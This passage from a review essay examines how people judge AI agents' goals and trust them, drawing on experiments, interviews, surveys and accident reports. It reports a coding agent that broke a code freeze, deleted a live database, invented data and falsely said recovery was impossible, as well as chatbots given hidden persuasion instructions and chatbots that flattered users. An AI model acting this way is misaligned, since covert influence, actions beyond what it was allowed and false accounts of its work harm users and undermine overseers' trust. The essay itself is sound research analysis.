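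He and colleagues counted people as well calibrated if they trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. That standard is questionable because the researchers had asked people about the outcome. The credit card plan was flawed but usually worked, so most of the people who trusted it were right about the result. The plan for Japan was good, but the agent then usually chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Trust was no better calibrated when judged by outcomes, since it was almost the same for a task that never succeeded as for one that nearly always did.

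Letting people change the plan did not improve their calibration. They occasionally repaired the currency plan, raising its success rate from 0% to between 10% and 13%. But they also damaged good plans, and success in the alarm task fell from about 92% to below 80%. Letting them approve or correct each action as it happened helped more with the trip to Japan, where success rose from about 5% to 22%, but most people still missed the agent's mistake.

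Participants in this experiment did not have to worry about whom the agent was working for. Users would learn even less about that from a plan. "Search for hotels near the office, compare them, book the best one" could be the plan of a faithful agent or of one driven by commissions, because the two differ in what they count as best.

### Agents that users help to write

Users might understand an agent's goals better if they wrote those goals themselves. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the United Kingdom to build agents that represented their preferences about home energy use. A language model first drafted a description of each person from a survey. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the draft and added any information they wanted the agent to have. They then answered three test questions and compared their answers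 with the agent's. If the answers differed too much, Fell revised the description and repeated the test.

Fell then gave new scenarios to the participants and their agents separately, without showing the participants their agents' answers. Later in the same survey, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But how closely the agents' answers matched the participants' ranged from nearly complete to almost none. The match was closest on questions where most people held the same view, so the personal description mattered least.

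The disagreements followed a pattern. Some people chose "neither" when asked whether they supported a proposal, but no agent did. In a scenario about charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available, some people opposed the proposal while their agents supported it, and the reverse never happened. These people worried about needing the car in a hurry, while their agents wrote about the benefits to the electricity grid. A participant who saw only their own agent could not have noticed this pattern.

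Fell argues that taking part encouraged people to trust the agents too much. The interview usually ended once the agent was giving acceptable answers, so people left having seen it succeed. They may also have felt attached to something they had helped to make, or mistaken a flattering general description for a personal one. Several preferred the agent's answer to their own, and some changed their minds to match it, which improved agreement.

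The study had 12 participants and no comparison group, so it can't show that taking part caused the overtrust. People given a finished agent might have been just as satisfied. Fell also points out that people have few settled views on unfamiliar questions about energy, so a mismatch may partly reflect a person answering differently on different days. That explains random disagreement better than it explains the charging scenario. The study is a useful warning about transparency because these users had read, corrected and approved a full description of their agent's intended goals, yet could not tell how it would act in a situation the description did not cover.

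### Confidence labels and warnings

Other interventions tell users how sure the agent is, or advise them to be careful, without showing its goals. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After answering, participants saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for half of the puzzles.

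The confidence labels were accurate for eight puzzles (high for right advice, low for wrong advice), reversed for seven, and "medium" for the other five. Seeing the advice raised the share of correct answers by 20 percentage points when the labels were accurate, but by only 2 points when they were reversed, which could be chance.

Fregosi and colleagues also measured both over-reliance and under-reliance. Their index of over-reliance, which measures how readily people dropped a right answer for the AI's wrong one, was 0.46 when the wrong advice was labelled high confidence and 0.14 when it was labelled low confidence. Their index of under-reliance, which measures how stubbornly people kept a wrong answer when the AI was right, was 5.96 for advice labelled low confidence and 0.53 for advice labelled high confidence. Accurate labels therefore reduced both errors, which few of the other displays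 have done. However, the study compared different puzzles in a fixed order, so the puzzles may account for some of the gap.

People followed the labels whether or not they were accurate, so labels like these help only when they are right. They would not protect users from an agent with its own agenda. A booking agent that marked every hotel that pays it commission "high confidence" would make the traveller's reliance worse. So would an agent that had no hidden aim but overestimated its own judgement.

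General advice to be sceptical seems to do even less. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, asked 131 people to sort images into two categories, first alone and later with advice from a supposed AI. Some had to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, and others had to classify geometric shapes by rules they had to work out. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then got worse in stages until it was right only 45% of the time, and finally recovered. The researchers told all participants that the AI was good but could make mistakes. They also told half of them to stay cautious, trust their intuition about possible errors and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

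The researchers measured performance with d′, a score for how well someone tells two categories apart, where 0 means guessing. They compared each person's score with and without advice:

| Change in d′ after receiving advice | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the advice was right | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| When the advice was wrong | −0.68 | −0.64 |
| Overall | +0.89 | +0.85 |

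People given the sceptical instruction gained slightly less from right advice, and this difference is fairly certain. They may also have been harmed slightly less by wrong advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Peters and Scharlau conclude that the instruction made performance worse. But the overall loss was tiny and both groups accepted about 77% of the advice, so the instruction may have hardly changed what people did.

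The instruction told people that some advice would be wrong but didn't help them identify which. A notice under a chatbot's text box saying that the chatbot can make mistakes has the same weakness.

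## Field experiments, interviews and surveys of AI users

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the task and knew the right answers. People who use an AI system for their own purposes decide what to ask it, and often nobody can tell afterwards whether its advice was good. Araujo (2026), in *Unpacking the dynamics of generative AI use in our daily lives*, points out that one assistant now serves many uses, from finding information to emotional support. Researchers might therefore have to judge its trustworthiness separately for each answer and each user. Because this is hard, studies of everyday use seldom measure calibration, and most record either what people did or what they believed.

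### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effects of a chatbot's hidden aim in conditions close to everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of the chatbot for eight weeks in August and September 2026.

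For 1,422 of the participants, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It was to do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted naturally. Everyone else used a chatbot without the instruction. At the end, 632 of these people also had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

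The table compares both kinds of persuasion with an ordinary chatbot. SD stands for standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Difference from an ordinary chatbot | Hidden arguments over eight weeks | One open argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in views towards the chatbot's side | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
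| "Trying to persuade me" | 0.13 SD higher | 1.55 SD higher |
| "Felt biased" | 0.12 SD higher | 1.28 SD higher |

The hidden arguments hardly changed people's views. The error range for the 0.034 figure is zero to 0.069, and the one-point change in support could be due to chance.

Some people noticed that the assistant had an agenda. The average rating for "trying to persuade me" rose by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, as it would if one user in fifteen gave a rating two points higher and all other ratings stayed the same. Users weren't asked what the assistant was arguing for, so those who noticed may have sensed a bias without identifying its aim. Users of the biased assistant were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

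Their reported trust did not fall, however, and they sent about as many messages as other users. The message count is weak evidence of reliance because the researchers paid everyone $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. The steady trust may have been reasonable, since the assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations and had no hidden aim in the rest. In the hotel case, a commission-driven agent whose interests conflicted with the traveller's in 3.4% of bookings would pick the best hotel 88% of the time, compared with 90% for an aligned agent.

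The chatbot changed people's views far more in the open conversation, where they could tell it wanted to persuade them. That isn't necessarily over-reliance, since informed people disagree about basic income and a good argument may change someone's mind. The trial measures how much influence an assistant with its own aim can have, but not whether people were right to be persuaded.

### Why shopping experiments find larger effects

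In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbot that promoted sponsored books had a much larger effect than the political chatbot, nearly tripling the share of people who chose one. One reason for the difference is that basic income rarely came up in the political chatbot's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it mentioned. The researchers then gave all participants an economics news story and suggested topics about money, but 40% of the political chatbot's users never saw a mention of basic income.

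A simple product separates how many people the chatbot reached from how much it moved them:

effect on everyone assigned = share reached × effect on those reached

0.034 ≈ 0.51 × 0.068

The instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If those people had shifted their views as much as people did in the open conversation, the overall effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. The instruction's limited reach therefore explains about half of the drop from 0.36 to 0.034 SD, and the weakness of the hidden arguments explains the rest. In a typical conversation that named basic income, the sentences naming it totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

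An earlier test on the same platform supports this explanation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as eight weeks of hidden arguments about basic income.

Shoppers raise the subject themselves, so every request for a hotel gives the agent a chance to influence the choice. They choose straight away and may have no strong preference among the options, whereas most of the voters already had an opinion and the chatbot was arguing against it. The political trial is therefore little reassurance to a traveller whose agent is driven by commission. It also doesn't show that the effects on shoppers would be as large outside the laboratory, where a buyer can compare prices on another site or ask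 a friend.

### Regret after an agent has acted

An agent that sends emails and changes files can act against its user without trying to persuade them. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied this with 20 computer science students and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The study was controlled, since the researchers set the tasks and made up the files, but the agent really acted. In the study by Park and colleagues, people only imagined handing over a task.

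After each task, students rated the agent from 1 to 5:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

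Students were comfortable letting the agent search, compare and plan, but all 20 named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task. Most still thought the email itself was adequate or good. In the scheduling task, 8 students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for this reaction, in which the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without permission. The email task fits this description only partly, because it had the lowest success rating as well as the lowest trust. Some of the lost trust may reflect a disappointing email. The researchers also asked students to name the most confusing or risky aspect of each task, which invites complaints.

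The agent had not exceeded its instructions either, because the task was to write the email and send it. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. The student knew and shared the agent's goal but had assumed it would stop before the last step. Reading an agent's goals correctly therefore includes knowing which limits it will observe while pursuing them. In the scheme by Mayer and colleagues, observing such limits is closer to integrity than to ability or benevolence.

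Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people mainly want control over actions that they can't undo and that other people will see. The file check partly supports this. A mistake there could have hurt a student's grade, but the agent only reported which file was final and left the submission to the student. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Of the 20 participants, 9 said they would restrict the agent to low-risk personal tasks in future, and 7 said they would use it for many everyday ones.

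### Approving, interrupting and refusing

Most of these students wanted better previews (15 of 20) and stronger confirmation prompts (13 of 20). However, users may not pay much attention to such prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic infers that many of them click without reading.

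The approval rate alone doesn't prove that. If 3% of the agent's requests deserve refusal, users who refuse 3% of requests might be catching every bad one, or they might be refusing at random and catching only 3% of the bad ones. Anthropic also cites the figure to support a new default that asks users for fewer approvals.

Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which is better evidence that they can be critical. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people trusted flawed plans 87% of the time. Programmers may judge plans better because they know their own project and have to deal with the consequences, though some may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds.

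Supervision also changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.)

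Anthropic interprets this as users changing their method with experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but a higher interruption rate needn't mean closer attention. Users who approve every step can refuse a bad one, so they need to interrupt the agent only once they stop approving each step. The most experienced users are also an unusual group, since they signed up after mid-September 2025 and had run hundreds of sessions by early 2026. Anyone who stopped trusting the agent would have dropped out before running that many.

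*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) avoids part of this problem by following the same 400 people over time, across 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The typical size of the changes they reviewed stayed the same. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same period in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

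The paper attributes the trend to habit under a growing workload. Reviewers might instead have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was usually sound. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how much of the approved code was faulty and whether reviewers missed more faults as they gained experience.

Logs are the best evidence of reliance because they record what people did in their own work, but they provide much less evidence of why. Anthropic used its Claude model to sort 500,000 interruptions by apparent reason. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Suspicion about the agent's aims is not among the common reasons, but users can stop an agent without typing why. The log can therefore look the same whether a user thinks the agent is working towards the wrong result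 or just wants to correct a file name.

### The motives users attribute

Interviews can reveal users' beliefs that don't appear in logs. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 people who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. The researchers collected two weeks of diary entries, interviewed every participant and read 75 of their chatbot conversations.

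Many participants saw the chatbot as neutral. They felt safe from judgement because they thought it had no opinions or ideology of its own, and some described its advice as objective. But a chatbot can be biased without having opinions. Velez and colleagues made their assistant argue for one side of the basic income debate just by adding a paragraph of instructions.

Others described the chatbot as a friend. One participant said it had no face, body or real emotions, but then called it "maybe like, you know, best friend". The chatbots' messages could have created this impression. They complimented or encouraged 16 of the participants, and said they were proud of or happy for some of them. One chatbot assured a participant who feared an abusive relative that it had seen many people in that situation and that none had come to harm, though it had no such experience.

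Half of the participants worried about flattery, and some linked it to the company's interests. One reasoned that a company would lose customers if its chatbot kept disagreeing with them. Eight worried more broadly about companies putting profit or competition ahead of people's interests. People could hold these beliefs and still use the chatbot often. The participant who spoke of a best friend also claimed to take everything the chatbot wrote with a grain of salt. An interview can't show which of these two statements guides the person's behaviour in a particular situation, such as after an argument.

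Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, asked 20 students to think aloud while using Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser (then running on GPT-4), to research a cooking ingredient and plan a weekend outing. Most pictured Copilot as a search engine that summarised popular results. When a result looked out of place, they often suspected that somebody had paid for it, as they had learned to do with search engines and social media. Students who relied on this cue would not notice a booking agent favouring hotels that paid it commission if those hotels looked suitable.

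Many students also assumed that Copilot favoured Microsoft's own pages, but this bothered them much less than paid advertising. One called it "just basic business". That distinction is hard to defend from the user's side, because either practice can put a worse page first. These students guessed a motive that conflicted with their interests but saw little reason to act on it.

Students trusted answers with citations and rarely opened the links. One student who asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme opened a cited health service page and found that it was about a training course called "Sage and Thyme" for talking to people in distress. The student still thought the answer was correct because it sounded logical.

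In both studies, researchers asked people to explain the system's behaviour. Seymour and colleagues asked students directly why Copilot had chosen particular websites, and some may have thought of a motive only when asked. Interviews can therefore show which motives people find believable, but not how often people think of those motives unprompted.

Some people say they use AI without trusting it. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. A medical student who had received a false figure in investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." A business owner's chatbot repeatedly promised to finish a presentation for investors, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself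 but kept using the chatbot because she felt it had improved her life in other ways.

Beacock and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, conclude that feeling more capable often outweighs users' concerns about reliability. They recruited only daily users, so the study excluded anyone who had given up on chatbots after a serious error. The feeling can also include a belief about the chatbot's motives. One musician said of hers, "It feels like the AI is invested in my growth."

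### Distrusting the company and using the chatbot

Surveys reach people whom these studies leave out, including those who avoid AI. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,119 US adults in February. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49% use chatbots and 59% distrust companies to manage AI responsibly. These percentages imply that at least 8% of adults do both, although the real overlap could be much larger.

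*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey published by the Quinnipiac University Poll in September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor, concluded that Americans "are not convinced AI's advances are in their interests".

That interpretation is reasonable, but it combines answers about company leaders with answers about harm. Neither measures whose interests people think an assistant puts first when they ask it for advice. Someone may expect harm from job losses or criminals' use of AI and still believe that their own chatbot acts in their interest. Before the manipulation experiment by Smith and colleagues, participants leaned slightly towards agreeing that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind.

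Different samples and questions could account for the contrast. But Araujo suggests that the same contrast could appear within one person, because people may be judging the agent, the technology or the company that provides it. A traveller might distrust a travel site but trust its booking agent because the agent is polite and has found good rooms. If the site's commissions determine what the agent recommends, the traveller already knows enough to doubt the agent but hasn't applied that knowledge.

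## Accident and incident reports

Logs of people using an AI agent seldom show what the users believed it was doing. After a serious accident, investigators try to find this out, and they can compare the machine's recorded settings with what the people in charge said at the time and what survivors remember. The best-documented cases come from aviation. Cockpit systems choose far fewer of their own steps than AI agents do, but they also pursue targets, such as a speed or an altitude, and pilots can be wrong about which target a system is pursuing.

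### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The captain at the controls was still training on the 777. An instructor sat beside him and a third pilot observed.

*Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the captain selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change" to bring the plane down faster because it was too high. That mode flies the plane to whatever altitude the crew has set. Rosenkrans (2015) writes in *Lasting Impact* that the captain had set 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier, in case he had to abandon the landing, and had apparently forgotten. The plane was below 3,000 feet, so the autopilot began to climb.

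The captain switched the autopilot off and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed, into HOLD, a mode that leaves the levers where the pilot puts them. He believed the autothrottle would go back to controlling the speed, and would activate by itself if the plane got too slow. The 777's autothrottle can activate by itself, but not in HOLD. A display in front of each pilot showed the word HOLD in green, but none of the three pilots noticed.

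Roger Cox, one of the investigators, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the speed fell from 169 knots to 109. The crew had selected 137 knots. After the speed dropped below that, 28 seconds passed before anyone added power.

The pilots misjudged the autothrottle's goal at that moment. They thought it was controlling the speed, but it had no active goal, because the captain had moved the levers without realising that this would make it stop controlling speed. They knew what the autothrottle was for, and it worked as designed, so they had not overestimated its ability.

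For most of the descent, the plane's speed gave the pilots little reason to doubt that the autothrottle was working. Down to about 500 feet, the plane was flying faster than 137 knots and slowing, and a working autothrottle would also have kept the power low. The speed display would have looked much the same either way until the last half minute or so, when a working autothrottle would have added power. The traveller whose best hotels all pay commission is in a similar position, because the first clear evidence of the mistake arrives when it starts to do harm.

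The crew could have saved the plane even with a mistaken belief about the autothrottle. The day was clear, and the instruments and the lights beside the runway showed that the plane was getting low. Cox argues that the crew should have corrected the plane's path and speed whatever the autothrottle was doing. The NTSB's summary page, *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, lists the accidental loss of speed control as one part of the probable cause, along with a badly managed descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. It also lists fatigue, training and inadequate documentation as contributing factors.

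The false belief probably contributed to the poor monitoring. William Bramble, another NTSB investigator, told an aviation safety conference that pilots look where they expect to find something, and these pilots expected the automation to control the speed. But the crew were also very busy, and a heavy workload draws attention away from instruments. The investigation can't show how much each factor contributed to the delay.

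Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed, but called their belief reasonable and blamed the design. KQED, a broadcaster, reports that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the design. Cox's interviews partly support the airline. Many other 777 pilots didn't know about the exception, the training slides left it out, and the simulator exercise showed the wake-up feature only when it worked. However, Informa Markets reports that some experienced pilots knew the problem well enough to call it the "FLCH Trap", after the autopilot mode. One Asiana instructor had warned a class that included the captain.

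### Mode confusion and automation surprise

A mode is a setting that determines what a machine controls and what its targets are. Someone who loses track of the active mode has mode confusion, and often then experiences an automation surprise, which Barshi describes in the magazine *HindSight* as automation behaving in a way its supervisor did not expect.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, surveyed airline pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300, whose flight computer can follow a programmed route and descent. About two thirds of the 135 who replied agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they didn't understand. Only 15% of the pilots who received the survey replied, and those who had had problems with the automation may have been more likely to reply.

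In one of these stories, a controller told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. They did, but forgot to change the cruising altitude in the computer. When the time came to descend, the computer was still using the old altitude, and the plane flew level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. Once the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer took the plane down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path.

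Sarter and Woods had 20 pilots fly a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Before takeoff, they asked each pilot how to abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Sixteen didn't mention switching off the autothrottle, which at that speed would have pushed the throttle levers forward again. Three of them realised their omission when asked directly. One of the four who included the step thought it was just standard procedure and couldn't explain why it mattered.

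Several pilots entered a new target without activating a mode to pursue it, and were surprised when the plane didn't respond. Sarter and Woods compare this to talking to a colleague, who would know to act on a new altitude. The intentional stance misled these pilots, who attributed a goal to the plane because a person in its place would have adopted one.

Flying experience doesn't seem to help pilots explain automation surprises. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, analysed how 178 airline pilots explained unexpected behaviour by properly working automation. In one scenario, the automation turned the plane too sharply and overshot the radio beam that leads to the runway, as a human pilot might, and 83% of pilots gave only correct explanations. In another, a programmed descent missed its required altitudes because of calculations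 that the computer does not display, and 21% gave only correct explanations. Pilots with more flying hours did no better.

Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching pilots what each mode controls, what data it uses, and what it does when it reaches or misses its targets, as well as what those targets are. The Asiana crew knew which speed they had selected, but not whether the autothrottle was controlling speed.

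### The Überlingen collision

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two planes. Both planes carried TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby traffic and, if a collision looks imminent, tells them to climb or descend. Two TCAS units coordinate their instructions so that one plane climbs while the other descends.

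The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's federal air accident investigators, reconstructs the last 50 seconds:

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | Crew begins to descend as TCAS calls "climb, climb" | TCAS calls "descend, descend", and the crew obeys within seconds |
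| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS calls "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision | Collision |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The pilot in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?", and the crew continued to descend.

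The cockpit recorder captured these words as they were spoken, so they are better evidence than a survivor's memory. They show whom the pilot followed but not why. The BFU gives three possible reasons and says it can't choose between them. He may have had high expectations of air traffic control, doubted that TCAS had the authority to overrule a controller, or not known that TCAS normally gives the other plane the opposite instruction.

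Of the three explanations, not knowing about the paired instructions is the closest to misunderstanding the system's goals. The pilot could hardly have been wrong about the final goal, which was to avoid a collision, but he may not have realized that his instruction was part of a plan for both aircraft. A pilot who knew about the pairing could have inferred from "climb" that the Boeing was probably descending. If either of the other explanations is right, he misjudged the reliability or the authority of TCAS, and understanding its plan better might have made no difference.

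The order of events may have mattered as much as any of these beliefs. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. By the time TCAS issued its instruction to climb, they had already begun to descend and thought they had dealt with the danger. People can under-rely on a system without distrusting it much, because they stick to a decision they are already carrying out.

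The pilots' instructions were also unclear. Their manual prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS instruction, but it also called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions and described TCAS as an aid for when there was no contact with a controller. None of the crew had practised with TCAS in a simulator.

The BFU names two immediate causes: the Tupolev crew's descent against TCAS, and the controller's instruction, which came at least a minute too late. The controller was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and a telephone fault distracted him. He also told the crew that the other plane was to their right when it was to their left. The BFU traces the accident further back to contradictory rules about TCAS and to managers who had tolerated single staffing at night for years. The crew had reasons for relying too little on TCAS and too much on the controller.

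### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent made by Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) adds that his instructions required the agent to show him every proposed change first.

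Lemkin's own posts suggest he may not have expected the agent to respect the freeze. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces one in which he says he had been keen to get back to work with Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". He could have anticipated another breach by counting the earlier ones, without any theory about the agent's goals. He may have expected the next breach to be as minor as those.

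The reason for the agent's action is less clear than in the aviation cases. It may have lost track of the freeze, which would be a failure of skill, or given another objective more weight than the instruction, which would be closer to a wrong goal. The agent said it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence because a model's explanation of its behaviour may not reflect the real cause. The commentary *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* attributes the risk to users who overestimate or misunderstand what coding agents can do.

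Lemkin's second mistake is easier to identify. He relied on the agent to assess the damage it had done, just after its actions had shown that he shouldn't. The agent told him that the deletion could not be undone, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation described a way to restore earlier versions, including database changes, and the company did recover his data. Lemkin considered the false answer part of a cover-up, since the agent had also invented reports and user data. But an agent that didn't know about the restore function could have given the same answer.

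Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and conceded that the deletion "should never be possible", according to Leo's Lightbulbs' *Oopsie Replit AI deletes massive amounts of code and data*. The company refunded Lemkin and promised to separate the agent from live systems. That remedy does not depend on users reading the agent correctly, whereas a written plan helps only if the agent stops to show it and the user spots the fault.

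### Hindsight and missing cases

A decision tends to look worse once people know it ended in disaster. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how people commonly blame a failure on whoever was at the controls and look no further. The Asiana and Überlingen investigators avoided this by also examining training, manuals and staffing. But the outcome still determines which decisions get such attention. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines planes carrying 677 people received conflicting instructions from TCAS and a controller. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, calls the circumstances nearly identical to those at Überlingen, but the pilots saw each other and the planes missed by 35 feet.

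Accident reports also leave out people who held the same wrong belief and came to no harm. Suppose that half of all 777 crews had misunderstood HOLD. Investigators would then find the misunderstanding in about half of crashed crews even if it never caused a crash. If it did cause one, they would find it every time. The discovery therefore multiplies the odds that the belief was to blame by only

P(crew held the belief | it caused the crash) / P(crew held the belief | it did not) = 1 / 0.5 = 2

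If only one crew in fifty had misunderstood HOLD, the same discovery would multiply the odds by 50. The case for blaming the belief at San Francisco is stronger than this calculation suggests, because investigators could trace each step from the captain's expectation to the idle engines. For Replit, the public evidence is mostly one user's posts and the agent's messages.

Incident databases can introduce errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry partly written by AI, refers to permanent data loss, although Replit had reversed the loss. A count of permanent losses based on the database would wrongly include this one.

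Sarter and Woods partly avoided the selection problem. Official safety reports covered only incidents serious enough to threaten a flight, so they collected examples of everyday surprises and then put every pilot in their simulator through the same awkward situations. This let them count the pilots who understood the automation as well as those who didn't. Their study shows how common misunderstandings are, but not how often they lead to a crash.

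Accident records are also likely to miss the misreading that matters most with a commission-driven agent, which is failing to realise that it serves someone else's interests. The autothrottle and TCAS served nobody whose interests conflicted with the pilots', and nothing suggests that Replit gained from deleting a customer's data. An agent with a hidden conflict of interest can do harm without any visible failure. If it costs a traveller an extra 80 euros on each trip, the traveller may never find out, and no investigator will look into it.
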